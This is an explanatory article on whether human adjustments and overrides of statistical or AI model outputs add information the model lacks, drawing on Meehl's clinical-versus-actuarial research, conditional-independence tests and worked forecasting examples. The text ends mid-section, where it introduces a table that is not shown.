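# Do human adjustments to model outputs add information the model lacks?

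## Models, adjustments and outcomes: the background

People often change the output of a statistical or AI model before anyone acts on it. For example, a planner at a food manufacturer receives a forecast of 100 cases of soup for next month, thinks it too low and enters 130. A month later the firm can check its sales to see whether 130 was closer than 100. It is harder to find out whether the planner had information the model lacked. The planner may have added the 30 cases because a supermarket's buyer mentioned a promotion on the phone, or because of a habit of raising every autumn forecast, worry about empty shelves or a passing mood. Any of these can produce a nearly correct figure once.

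### The notation, on the soup forecast

A few symbols keep these possibilities apart.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the soup case |
|---|---|---|
| X | Features: the recorded inputs the model can use | past sales, price, time of year |
| U | Private information: facts the person can observe and the model cannot | the buyer's phone call |
| m | Model output, before a person changes it | 100 |
| h | The person's final answer | 130 |
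| a | Adjustment, h − m | +30 |
| Y | Outcome: what actually happened | sales of, say, 125 |
| e | Model error, Y − m | +25 |

After the adjustment, the error is Y − h, which equals e − a. Here that is 25 − 30, or −5. A perfect adjustment would equal the model's error, but the planner has to choose a before anyone can observe e.

Analysts commonly score a set of forecasts by the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors. Squaring keeps misses in opposite directions from cancelling out, and it makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. In the month above, the planner cut the squared error from 625 to 25.

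One month of data proves little, so this example uses four months of invented figures. The model forecasts 100 each month. Two planners each add 30 to the forecast in one month and 10 in another, and leave the other two forecasts unchanged.

| Month | Sales (Y) | Model error (e) | First planner's a | Second planner's a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | +30 | +30 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | +30 |
| 3 | 90 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
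| 4 | 120 | +20 | +10 | 0 |

The model alone has a mean squared error of 350. The first planner's adjustments reduce it to 50, and the second's raise it to 650. A firm that tracked only how often and by how much its planners adjusted the model's output could not tell these two apart. They differ in whether their adjustments rise and fall with the model's errors. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1 (they move in exactly opposite directions) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (they move together perfectly). The correlation between a and e is about 0.90 for the first planner and about −0.65 for the second.

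Even a high correlation does not show that the planner has information missing from X. Perhaps the model ignores the season, and the first planner knows that soup sells in cold months. The date is already in X, so a better model could make the same correction without the planner. To rule this out, the firm would have to compare months with the same past sales, price, time of year and other recorded inputs. In some of those months the planner said 130 and in others 100. If sales have the same distribution in both groups, the planner's figure adds no information about sales beyond what is in X. Statisticians call this conditional independence of Y and h given X. If sales run higher in the months marked 130, the planner's figure contains information from outside X.

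### Adjustments, overrides and corrections

An adjustment, such as the planner's, replaces one number with another, so it has a size and a direction. An override replaces a yes/no recommendation with a different decision. For example, a doctor may admit a patient when the recommendation based on a hospital's risk score is to send her home. An override leaves no numerical difference to calculate. The doctor's decision also changes what happens to the patient next, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the score was wrong.

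Developers can use human corrections to train an AI system further, as when a reviewer rewrites its answer to a question about a tenancy agreement and the edited text becomes the preferred answer in training. Often no later event shows which version was right, so there may be no obvious outcome Y to judge the correction against.

How a firm should respond to such changes depends on what they contain. If the planner's extra cases come from phone calls, the firm should keep the planner and perhaps start recording the calls. If they come from habit, the firm can build the useful part of the habit into the model and drop the rest. The two look the same from the outside, and asking the planner may not help much. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, point out that professionals who make predictions often get no systematic feedback on them. They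 suspect that few clinical psychologists check a diagnosis against the client's life years later, and those who do may falsely remember having known the outcome all along.

### Clinical and actuarial judgment

Psychologists have argued for decades over a closely related question. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of making a prediction from the facts of a case. In clinical judgment, a person weighs the facts in their head, perhaps after discussing them with colleagues. In actuarial judgment, also called statistical or mechanical judgment, the prediction comes from an equation, a table or a fixed scoring rule, so the same facts always produce the same result. "Clinical" here covers judgments by loan officers and parole boards as well as doctors.

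The distinction concerns how facts are combined, whatever their source. An equation can include an interviewer's rating of how hostile an applicant seemed, and a psychiatrist can consider a test score when making an intuitive judgment.

The oldest comparison known to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, dates from 1928. The sociologist Burgess took 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois and 21 recorded facts about each, such as the nature of the crime and the number of previous offences. He counted how many of the facts were favourable, without weighting them. Prison psychiatrists also judged the chances of success. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the hit rates that Meehl reported for two of them. Their predictions of success were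 right 85 and 80 percent of the time, against 76 percent for the count, but their predictions of failure were right only 30 and 51 percent of the time, against 69 percent. The psychiatrists also set aside an unknown number of cases as doubtful, while the count covered every case.

Sarbin's 1943 study of college grades compared an equation with counsellors who had much more information. For each of 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota, a clerk put two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude score, into the equation. The counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, had the same two numbers plus interest and personality tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. Their predictions correlated 0.35 with actual grades for men and 0.69 for women, against 0.45 and 0.70 for the equation. The extra information gave the counsellors no visible advantage. Meehl saw no significant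 difference between the methods in 1954, but Grove and Meehl later described the equation's lead among men as significant.

Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared actuarial predictions with clinicians', depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because its test statistics had been inflated. Meehl's conclusion was cautious. Nearly all the studies concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he wanted further work to find out where each method did better.

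He also set ground rules for a fair comparison, two of which Dawes and colleagues single out as the most important. First, the clinician and the formula should use exactly the same data. Second, the formula must not benefit from overfitting, which happens when an analyst tunes a formula so closely to one set of cases that it fits chance patterns as well as real ones. An overfitted formula predicts new cases less accurately than the cases it was tuned on. Researchers can guard against this by testing on new cases, by fixing equal weights in advance, or by using a sample so large that chance hardly affects the weights. Researchers mostly followed the second rule but often broke the first, usually by giving the clinician extra information.

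In 1986 Meehl cited nearly 90 studies comparing clinicians with statistical formulas, of which hardly half a dozen favoured the clinician even weakly. In 1993 Dawes and colleagues put the total closer to 140. One of their examples comes from Pennsylvania, where a parole board followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 final decisions. When researchers checked the parolees a year after release, none of the interviewers' ratings of prognosis or risk correlated more than 0.06 with any of the outcomes. A formula with three inputs (type of offence, number of convictions, breaches of prison rules) reached 0.22. The formula clearly did better than the interviewers but still predicted poorly, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the parolees' outcomes.

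The fullest count comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. Grove and Meehl summarised it in 1996, and Grove and four colleagues published it in full in 2000. It covered 136 studies of health or human behaviour, with 617 separate comparisons. For each study, the researchers took the median difference in accuracy between the two methods and converted it to a common scale. They called a study decisive if this difference was at least 0.1, which corresponds to hit rates of 50 and 60 percent, or correlations of 0.50 and 0.57.

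By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 found the two roughly equal and 8 favoured the clinician. The 8 did not cluster in any one field or profession. Grove and Meehl attributed them to a combination of sampling error and the clinicians' extra information. In most of the 136 studies the clinician had all the information the formula had and more, and the reverse was never true. More experience or longer training made little or no difference to how clinicians performed against the formula.

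### From contests to contributions

All these studies test whether a person or a model predicts better. The soup manufacturer instead wants to know whether the planner's change improves the forecast of a model it already owns and plans to keep using. A planner whose unaided forecasts are worse than the model's in most months could still have information about the promotion that the model lacks.

The 64 ties are just as uninformative on this point. Two equally accurate forecasters may make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds nothing to the first, or they may make unrelated mistakes. If both have the same mean squared error, and their errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the simple average of their forecasts has half the mean squared error of either. A count of wins and ties doesn't distinguish these cases. A win for the person wouldn't settle much either, since someone may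 beat a crude formula merely by making better use of X, which a better formula could also do.

Meehl's rule that the person and the formula must use the same data is sensible for comparing methods, but it excludes the most obvious thing a person could contribute, which is extra information. If the planner and the model see identical facts, U is empty by design. Dawes and colleagues argue that when the clinician has extra facts, only a win for the formula is clear evidence about the methods. If the clinician wins, the extra facts may be the reason, and the formula might have won if it had received them too.

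Their medical example supports this. In a 1989 study, an intensive-care specialist who had examined the patients and taken their histories predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for severe illness. Its successor, APACHE-III, later outperformed such judgment in predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital. The bedside examination makes the 1989 study a poor comparison of methods, but it is also the most likely source of anything people add to a model. Blattberg and Hoch, who studied business forecasts in 1990, focused on what people add. They found that their experts had inside information that the models lacked, and recommended giving equal weight to the model and the manager.

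A person can also hold useful information and fail to include it in the final answer. In 1972 Einhorn asked pathologists to rate biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, on nine features and to give an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula built from the same pathologists' nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival. Testing only the overall ratings would have missed the useful information the pathologists had seen in the slides.

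Some studies closer to the planner's case split people's judgments into three parts: one that a weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce, a random part, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition. According to Dawes and colleagues, only the first part correlated with outcomes. They think this explains why clinicians failed to improve a formula's predictions in the few experiments that let them revise those predictions. This is evidence against adjustments that come from a second look at the same facts. But the method needs inputs that researchers can write down and code, so it provides little evidence about a planner who has just learned something by phone.

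## What it means for an adjustment to add information

Statisticians write the conditional independence of the outcome and the person's answer, given the recorded inputs, as

Y ⊥ h | X

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, describe a person as adding nothing to the recorded data X if, once X is known, the person's judgment h does not help predict the outcome Y.

The condition applies equally to the final answer, h, and to the adjustment, a. The model computes its output, m, from the inputs, X, so anyone who knows X also knows m and can subtract it from h to find a.

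Alur and colleagues treat the outcome Y and the person's answer h as two unknown functions of X and U, each with separate noise added. Y and h can then stay related among cases with the same X only if U affects both. A buyer's phone call about a promotion meets this condition if the promotion raises sales and the planner responds to it. If the planner adds 30 cases only because the call was pleasant, the call affects h but not Y. If the buyer mentions the promotion and the planner forgets about it, the promotion affects Y but not h. In both of these cases the planner knows something the model doesn't, but the forecast doesn't improve. The set-up also assumes that the planner's figure does not itself change sales, for example by prompting the firm to advertise.

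### A less accurate expert who knows more

It is tempting to look for extra information by checking whether the person predicts better than the model. Alur and colleagues give an artificial example in which this goes wrong. X is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2, and U anywhere between −1 and 1. The outcome is

Y = X + U + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has a variance of 1. The model sees only X, so its best prediction is X itself. Its mean squared error is 1.33, of which 1 comes from the noise and 0.33 from U.

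The expert sees both X and U but reports only

h = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise,

where the sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and the noise is the expert's own, again with a variance of 1. This is a crude way to use good information. The expert treats an X of 0.1 exactly like an X of 1.9, and the mean squared error is 2.67, twice the model's. The fault might lie only in the scale of the answers, as with someone who gets the direction right but always exaggerates. Alur and colleagues allowed for this by rescaling and shifting all the expert's answers in whatever way best fitted the outcomes. The error fell to 1.92, which is still well above the model's.

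Even so, the expert has information that is unavailable to the model. When X is 0.5, the model always predicts 0.5. Among these cases, the expert's answers average 2 and the outcomes average 1 when U is positive, and both average 0 when U is negative. Higher answers therefore go with higher outcomes even when X is the same, so Y and h are not independent given X. Someone with both the expert's answer and the model's prediction could reduce the mean squared error from 1.33 to about 1.21 by subtracting sign(X) from the answer and adding a quarter of the remainder to the prediction.

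A second expert ignores U and reports sign(X) plus noise. This expert adds no information, because the report depends only on X and chance. Yet the mean squared error is again 2.67, because guessing +1 or −1 for a number between −1 and 1 adds as much squared error, on average, as leaving the number out. The two experts are equally accurate, but only the first has information to add.

### Information beyond what?

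Suppose again that a planner's only advantage is knowing that soup sells in cold months. The model forecasts 100 cases every month, and the planner changes this to the true seasonal averages, 120 in cold months and 80 in warm ones. Among months with the same model output, the planner's figure predicts sales well, so the adjustment adds information beyond that output. It adds none beyond the recorded features, because the date is already in X and the planner forecasts 120 for every cold month, which doesn't help predict which cold months will sell best.

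Alur and colleagues cover both comparisons with one condition, since X can stand either for all the recorded features or for the prediction of one model. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, add a baseline between the two. They choose a class of models that someone could realistically build for the task, such as formulas that a regulator could read or neural networks of a certain design, and test whether the person's answer contains a signal that no model in the class can extract from X. A person can pass this test by knowing an unrecorded fact, by using a rule too complicated for the class, or both.

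For the soup firm, let the feasible class be all additive formulas, which give each recorded input a separate effect and sum the effects. The table compares three things a planner might know and use.

| What the planner knows | Adds to this model's output? | Adds to any additive formula? | Adds to any function of the recorded features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup sells better in cold months | Yes | No | No |
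| A discount lifts sales more in cold months than in warm ones | Yes | Yes | No |
| A supermarket has planned a promotion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The firm could replace the planner who adjusts for the season by adding the season to its additive formula. An additive formula cannot make the effect of a discount depend on the month, so for that the firm needs a more flexible kind of model, though it already has the data. No model can find the promotion in records that do not mention it, so the firm must either record the phone calls or keep listening to the planner.

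A person's adjustment can also add information to the recorded features while appearing to add none to the model's output. Suppose an unscheduled school holiday raises sales by 10 cases at seaside shops and lowers them by 10 at city shops. The model forecasts 100 cases for both kinds of shop, and the planner, who hears about the holiday early, adds 5 at every shop. Across all forecasts of 100, sales are no higher on average when the planner adds 5 than when the planner doesn't. Once the firm separates the two kinds of shop, however, the +5 is a reliable sign of high sales at seaside shops and low sales at city shops. A firm that looked only at average sales for each pair of model output and planner's figure would miss this.

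### Informative adjustments that make the forecast worse

The expert in the artificial example had useful information, but replacing the model's prediction with the expert's answer would have doubled the error. A little algebra shows when this happens. Assume that a and e each average zero, and that the firm applies only a share k of every adjustment. With k = 0 it uses the model's output, and with k = 1 it accepts the person's figure in full. The remaining error is e − ka, and its mean square is

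MSE(k) = Var(e) − 2k Cov(a, e) + k² Var(a).

Here Var is the variance, and Cov(a, e), the covariance, is the average product of a and e. It is positive when they tend to move in the same direction. Now define

β = Cov(a, e) / Var(a).

This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the model's error from the adjustment. If β is 0.3, an adjustment of +10 goes with a model error of about +3. Substituting β into the first equation gives the change in error compared with using the model alone:

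MSE(k) − Var(e) = k(k − 2β) Var(a).

If β is positive, the right-hand side is negative for every k between 0 and 2β and lowest at k = β. If β is negative, the firm can lower the error by moving the forecast a little in the opposite direction from the person. So whenever β is not zero, the adjustment carries linear information about the model's error that the firm can use to improve the forecast. Taking the adjustment in full means setting k = 1, which lowers the error only if β exceeds 1/2.

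For example, let Var(e) = 100, Var(a) = 100 and Cov(a, e) = 30, so that β = 0.3.

| Share of the adjustment taken (k) | Calculation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 100 − 18 + 9 | 91 |
| 0.6 | 100 − 36 + 36 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 − 60 + 100 | 140 |

If a firm let this person overwrite the model's forecasts, its error would rise by 40 percent, and it might reasonably conclude that the person knew nothing. But if it moved the forecast by 30 percent of each adjustment, its error would fall by 9 percent.

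For the same reason, contests like the ones Meehl collected are poor evidence of what a person could contribute. The final answer h has a smaller mean squared error than m exactly when β is above 1/2, so a contest tests only whether β is that high. A person with a β between 0 and 1/2 loses the contest, even though using a fraction β of their adjustments would reduce the model's error. The expert in the example from Alur and colleagues has a β of about 0.21, and using 21 percent of that expert's adjustments would reduce the error from 1.33 to about 1.23. This is slightly worse than the 1.21 above because the adjustment includes a part that depends only on X and doesn't help predict the model's error. Subtracting sign(X) first removes that part.

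A β of 0.3 can arise in different ways. One planner might respond to real news by exactly the right amount but also make random changes, so that 30 of the 100 units of variance in a are signal and 70 are noise. Another might add no noise but make every adjustment more than three times the right size. In both cases, the lowest error the firm can reach using a alone is 91. If the noisy planner wrote down the reason for each change, and the firm could use this to separate the news from the noise, the error would fall to 70. The same records from the overreacting planner would not reduce the error, because there is no noise to remove.

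How far a person's mistakes overlap with the model's also affects β. The person's own error is Y − h, and since a is the difference between the model's error and the person's,

Cov(a, e) = Var(e) − Cov(Y − h, e).

If the two errors are uncorrelated, or tend to go in opposite directions, Cov(a, e) is at least as large as Var(e). β is then positive however inaccurate the person is, although it may be very small. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, reach a related result for a decision-maker who is unsure how good the available information is. When the AI system's errors are negatively correlated with the human's, this decision-maker can find strategies guaranteed to improve expected utility. They also observe that people routinely fail to make such gains in practice, even when the model provides a useful signal.

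When a and e do not average zero, we can replace the covariance with the average of their product and the variance with the average of a². For the two soup planners in the background section, the resulting ratios are 1.1 and −0.1. The firm should therefore accept the first planner's adjustments and even enlarge them slightly, while the second planner's are worth almost nothing.

β is a convenient number but a weaker test than conditional independence, and it can mislead in two ways. It can be zero when the adjustment is informative. Imagine a planner who hears that something unusual is coming and adds or subtracts 20 cases at random, when in fact sales always rise after such news. The direction of the adjustment is useless, but its size predicts high sales. β can also differ from zero when the person knows nothing beyond m. If the model's high forecasts tend to be too high and its low ones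 too low, a planner who automatically pulls every forecast towards the average will have a positive β. Anyone could do the same with a pocket calculator. To rule this out, an analyst has to compare different adjustments to the same forecast, or include m in the regression when working with company data.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains in general terms how good information can lead to worse results. It studies a person who receives an AI system's recommendation, but the algebra is the same when a person adjusts a model's output. For squared error and some related measures, the paper proves that the actual gain equals the gain from the best possible use of the new information minus a penalty for using it badly. In the numerical example, suppose that taking 30 percent of the adjustment is the best possible use of it. The best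 possible gain is then 9, because squared error falls from 100 to 91. The penalty is the average squared distance between taking all of the adjustment and taking 30 percent of it, which is 0.7² × 100, or 49. The actual gain is therefore 9 − 49 = −40, which matches the rise in squared error from 100 to 140.

### Information that changes a decision

The soup firm cares about squared error because it has to decide how much soup to make. A more accurate forecast is worth something to it only if it leads to a better decision. The marginal decision value of a person's answer is therefore

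V = (best expected payoff using m and h) − (best expected payoff using m alone).

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of any signal added to an existing set of decisions, including human decisions added to an AI system's predictions, as the resulting increase in the best achievable expected payoff. An ideal decision-maker would achieve this payoff by knowing how often each combination of prediction, human decision and outcome occurs, and always choosing the option with the highest expected payoff. The increase cannot be negative, because the ideal decision-maker can ignore the human decisions.

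However, it can be zero even when h is informative. Guo and colleagues use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The loss is 0 for a correct decision, 100 for being caught in the rain without an umbrella, and 50 for carrying one on a dry day. Taking the umbrella therefore minimizes expected loss whenever the chance of rain is above one third.

Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 50 and being caught in the rain without one means a loss of 100, so it is best to take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one third. A weather model gives a 70 percent chance, and a neighbour who reads the clouds well can narrow this to 60 or 80 percent, each equally likely. The neighbour adds information, since it rains more often after one answer than after the other. But it is best to take the umbrella after either answer, so the expected loss is 15 with or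 without the neighbour. Now suppose the model says 40 percent and the neighbour can narrow this to 20 or 60, again equally likely. Without the neighbour, it is best to take the umbrella, at an expected loss of 30. With the neighbour, it is best to leave it at home at 20 percent and take it at 60. The expected loss is 20 in either case, so the neighbour reduces it by 10. The neighbour shifts the probability by 20 points here, compared with 10 in the first example, but the information is useful here because one of the possible answers falls below one third and changes the decision.

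Conversely, two sources can be nearly useless alone but valuable together. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects 0.1 percent of patients. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70 percent of the patients who have it and 1 percent of those who do not, and their mistakes are unrelated. Because the disease is so rare, a patient examined and flagged by only one source has just a 6.5 percent chance of being ill. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1 percent. If treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of illness is above 50 percent, a hospital with either source alone would never treat anyone, so a trial of the doctor alone would find that the doctor's opinion has no value for treatment decisions. But when the AI system is already in place, the doctor's opinion determines who gets treatment.

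V measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain, but real ones often gain less. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool for matching jobseekers with employment programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions, so few jobseekers can have benefited from them, however valuable they could have been. A planner's good advice can likewise go unused.

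### Better reasoning and unrecorded facts

Under conditional independence, an expert counts as adding no information if h depends only on X and chance, even if the expert understands X better than the model does. Some people will feel that this is the wrong standard, because such an expert surely contributes something.

Alur and colleagues (2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms from a public competition on 500 chest X-rays. One task was to recognise atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Both groups saw only the X-rays, and the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms overall. But for 148 of the patients, nearly 30 percent, all eight algorithms predicted atelectasis, so their outputs could not separate patients with the condition from those without it. The radiologists could distinguish them to some extent, correctly clearing between 19 and 48 percent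 of the patients without atelectasis while missing between 7 and 27 percent of those who had it.

These radiologists clearly added information to the output of all eight algorithms, but none beyond what was in the X-rays, which were all they had to go on. The size of their advantage is a little uncertain, because the "true" diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists. Some of their apparent skill may be agreement with colleagues who learned to read X-rays the same way.

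The objection is right that the radiologist's insight is useful whatever its source. A hospital that has only these eight algorithms would do well to ask a radiologist about the 148 patients. But the source determines what could replace the radiologist. A better algorithm could in principle find evidence that is in the image, but not evidence that came from talking to the patient. The objection is therefore a good reason to report results against a feasible class of models as well as against X, but not to give up the stricter criterion.

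Nobody could learn some functions of X from the patients available, or compute them in a reasonable time, so a person who fails the strict criterion may still be irreplaceable for years. Alur and colleagues suggest one way to connect the two standards. If the feasible class contains everything that can be computed efficiently, and human thought is subject to the same limits, then a person whose predictions no model in the class can reproduce must have information that isn't in X.

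Another objection is that whether an adjustment counts as adding information depends on what someone happened to record. Emergency departments use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to help decide whether a patient with bleeding in the stomach or bowel needs to stay in hospital. The score combines nine facts about the patient, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood). It reduces the haemoglobin reading to a six-point scale and leaves out blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse. Alur and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that the hospital's electronic record may not even show whether a patient takes these drugs.

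Whether a doctor's decision adds information depends on what X includes, even if the doctor's knowledge and decision stay the same. Suppose a doctor admits one patient because of a haemoglobin reading at the bad end of its band, and another because the patient mentioned taking blood thinners. If X is the score or its nine coarse inputs, both decisions can add information. If X includes the exact haemoglobin reading, only the second can. If X also includes blood thinner use, because the hospital has added a box for it to the admission form, neither can.

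This is a fair description of the criterion, but it is not a defect, because information is always relative to what someone already has. A newspaper is still informative even if a person who has already read it learns nothing new from it. But the claim that doctors add information is incomplete until someone says what X contains. Alur and colleagues partly dealt with this by repeating their statistical test with three versions of X: the score alone, its nine coarse inputs, and the same inputs with exact readings. They found evidence of extra information each time, although the last test used pairs of patients who were similar rather than identical.

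The choice of X matters even more with images. In another experiment from the 2024 paper, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The researchers trained a model on 33 features from each photograph, such as the number of people and their spread of ages. The model was right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for the best group of human judges. Among photographs to which the model gave similar scores, the human guesses still helped to predict success. Since the judges saw only the photographs, they added information to what simple models could learn from the 33 features, but not to the photographs themselves.

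As more information is added to X, fewer cases share the same values, until every patient is unique. An analyst then has no group of identical patients in which to compare the doctor's decisions, and must assume that similar patients can stand in for one another. Differences in timing can also distort the comparison. If X includes a blood result that arrived an hour after the doctor's decision, the comparison attributes to the record something the doctor may have worked out first. If the doctor has seen a result that arrived after the model ran, the doctor may look better informed only because the model's output is out of date.

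## Facts the model was not given

The simplest thing a person can add to a model's output is a fact missing from its inputs. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells an example from Meehl. According to an actuarial table, a certain Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will put the chance near zero, while the table's estimate stays at 90 percent because it doesn't include the injury. Psychologists now use the term "broken-leg case" when a rare, decisive fact outside a model makes its prediction wrong for an individual.

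People often extend the example into a general defence of human judgment. If a person can correct the table about the professor, the argument goes, a parole board can correct a risk score for a prisoner with unusual circumstances. For this to work, four premises have to be true:

1. There are decisive facts that the model lacks.
2. People notice these facts in time.
3. People know which way each fact moves the outcome, and roughly how far.
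4. People do not see such facts in cases where there are none.

All four hold for the professor. Grove and Meehl point out that two facts in his case are nearly certain. Anyone can see that he is in a hip cast, and universal experience shows that a hip cast stops people from getting about. They argue that in most predictions about behaviour, people know neither the special fact nor its effect with anything like this accuracy.

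### Finding the facts and judging their effect

Hardly anyone disputes that such facts exist. Nikolopoulos notes in *Forecasting with quantitative methods the impact of special events in time series* that statistical models produce good baseline forecasts but miss the timing and impact of events such as promotions and strikes. Grove and Meehl accept that many different facts, each too rare to include in a formula, may together affect a sizeable group of cases. A soup firm might see only one cannery strike and one recall of a rival's product in ten years, but a fair share of its months could contain some rare event of this kind.

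Other decisive facts are unknowable when the prediction is made. Dawes and colleagues give the example of a parolee who happens to meet old friends in his first few days out of jail. The meeting may determine whether he offends again, but it hasn't happened by the time of the hearing, so neither a formula nor a parole board can take it into account. A list of everything that mattered in past cases therefore overstates what a person could have added beforehand.

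A person may only need to be in the right place to notice a fact. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Sutton in which doctors who had seen the patients were more accurate than a formula, as they were in the intensive-care study of the same year.

Extra facts don't always improve judgments. Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, describe studies of admissions officers, employers and other gatekeepers who judged candidates from a file, with or without an unstructured interview. Their judgments were less accurate with the interview. Interviews reveal things that are not in the file, so interviewers probably cannot tell which of them matter, or give them too much weight.

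This makes the third premise hard to satisfy, because people are poor at learning from experience which facts go with which outcomes. According to Bishop and Trout, the relations people report seeing reflect their prior theories more than the data, and they tend to notice an unexpected relation only when it is very strong. People can then accept a plausible story in place of evidence. For years, experts blamed infantile autism on rejection by the mother, because parents of autistic children could recall times when they had not been accepting, though most other parents presumably could have too. A clinician who held this theory might have been completely confident, without justification, in treating a distant mother as a broken leg.

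Bishop and Trout make an exception for people who have a well-supported theory of what causes the outcome. Their example is a rule for estimating how far prostate cancer has spread, based on the patient's age, a blood test, a biopsy score and a scan. Doctors understand why three of these four inputs predict the spread, so they have some basis for recognising a patient for whom the rule will fail. Such experts can sometimes improve on a rule, particularly when they use a fact it omits. In their clearest case, a psychologist who had developed a rule for predicting whether people convicted of child sexual abuse would reoffend conceded that it needed correcting if it gave a dead person more than a zero chance of reoffending.

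### Exceptions that are not there

The last premise has the most experimental evidence against it. Researchers tested it by showing people a rule's answer, or the rule itself, and letting them depart from it.

Rorer and Goldberg asked judges to decide whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic. The judges saw each patient's profile on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that produces scores on ten clinical scales and several scales that check the validity of the answers. They also saw the classification given by the Goldberg rule, a simple formula that classifies about 70 percent of such cases correctly, and could follow or override it. Every judge would have done better by always following the rule.

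Leli and Filskov (1984) found much the same when clinicians used test results to identify deterioration caused by brain damage. Two groups of clinicians who had the rule's conclusions were right in 68 and 75 percent of cases, while the rule alone was right in 83 percent.

The judges and the rules in these experiments worked from the same test scores, so the judges had no outside facts to find. The experiments show how readily people see exceptions that aren't there, but they didn't test how well people recognise real ones. The results are therefore weaker evidence against the broken-leg argument than they seem.

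In a baseball experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), which Dawes and colleagues summarise, participants had to pick out winners of the National League's Most Valuable Player award between 1940 and 1961. The researchers told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70 percent of the time. Using this rule for every question would have given 14 correct answers. On average, participants who knew a lot about baseball and those who knew little both scored below 14. The knowledgeable group did worse and reported using the rule less often. Some of them may have remembered who won, which would have been a good reason to override the rule, but their other departures from it lost them more correct answers than any such memories gained. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have run experiments of this type in only a few settings.

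Sawyer found in a 1966 review that clinicians did not outperform the formula even in studies where they had information it lacked. The usual explanation is that people find more exceptions than there are, so their mistaken overrides outnumber the correct ones. Dawes, Faust and Meehl offered this explanation in a 1989 article, and Bishop and Trout later repeated it.

Grove and Meehl support this with an argument from the overall record of clinicians against formulas. In a yes/no prediction, the two are equally accurate wherever they agree. Where they disagree, one is right and the other is wrong. If a person departs from the formula in a share d of all cases, and is right in a share r of those, the person's accuracy exceeds the formula's by

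d × r − d × (1 − r) = d(2r − 1).

Overrides improve a formula's accuracy only when more than half of them are right. Because clinicians have so rarely beaten formulas, Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' broken-leg overrides, which rely on facts the formula was not given, tend to be wrong.

The conclusion is too strong, for a reason Grove and Meehl themselves give. Many disagreements may not involve a special fact. The clinician may simply weigh the ordinary facts less well, or less consistently, than the formula does. Suppose the clinician and the formula disagree in 100 cases, and the clinician is right in all 10 that involve a real broken leg but in only 36 (40 percent) of the 90 ordinary ones. The clinician is then right in 46 cases and does worse than the formula, even though every broken-leg override was correct. If this clinician stopped making broken-leg overrides, accuracy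 would fall further.

In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggested that clinicians should generally follow the formula and set a high threshold for departing from it. Meehl had already advised in 1957 overriding a well-tested rule when the situation is "as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom".

### The arithmetic of false alarms

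A numerical example shows why the threshold has to be high. Suppose a model makes 10,000 yes/no predictions, and 1 percent of the cases contain a broken leg. The model is always wrong in these cases and right in 80 percent of the others. A person reviews every prediction and reverses the model's answer whenever they see a broken leg. They spot 90 percent of the real broken legs, but they also mistakenly see one in 5 percent of the ordinary cases.

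| | Cases | Model right | Overrides | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | 100 | 0 | 90 | +90 |
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 7,920 | 495 | −297 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,920 | 585 | −207 |

Of the 495 false alarms, 396 turn a correct prediction into a wrong one and 99 happen to fix a wrong one, for a net loss of 297 correct predictions. Overall accuracy falls from 79.2 to about 77.1 percent, even though the person catches nearly every real exception.

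Let b be the share of broken legs, s the share of them that the person spots, f the false-alarm rate among ordinary cases, and c the model's accuracy in ordinary cases. The change in accuracy is

bs − (1 − b) f (2c − 1).

Setting this to zero gives the highest false-alarm rate at which overriding breaks even:

f = bs / [(1 − b)(2c − 1)].

In the example, this is 0.009 / 0.594, or about 1.5 percent. The next table shows how it varies when the person still spots 90 percent of the broken legs.

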